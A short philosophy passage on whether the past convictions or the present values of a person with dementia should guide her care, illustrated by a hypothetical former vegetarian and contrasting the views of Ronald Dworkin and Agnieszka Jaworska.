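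The question matters most in practice when a person can no longer make her own decisions. Suppose that Ana gives up meat on principle at 55, and at 80, with dementia, happily reaches for ham. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that we should respect the convictions that shaped such a person's life while she was competent. Agnieszka Jaworska replied in 1999 that many people with dementia can still value things, even when they have lost track of their lives as a whole, and that their present values deserve weight too. If Ana only enjoys the taste, Jaworska's point may not apply, and her family could reasonably keep serving her vegetables. If she now thinks that sharing a meal with her family matters more than avoiding meat, the choice would be harder.
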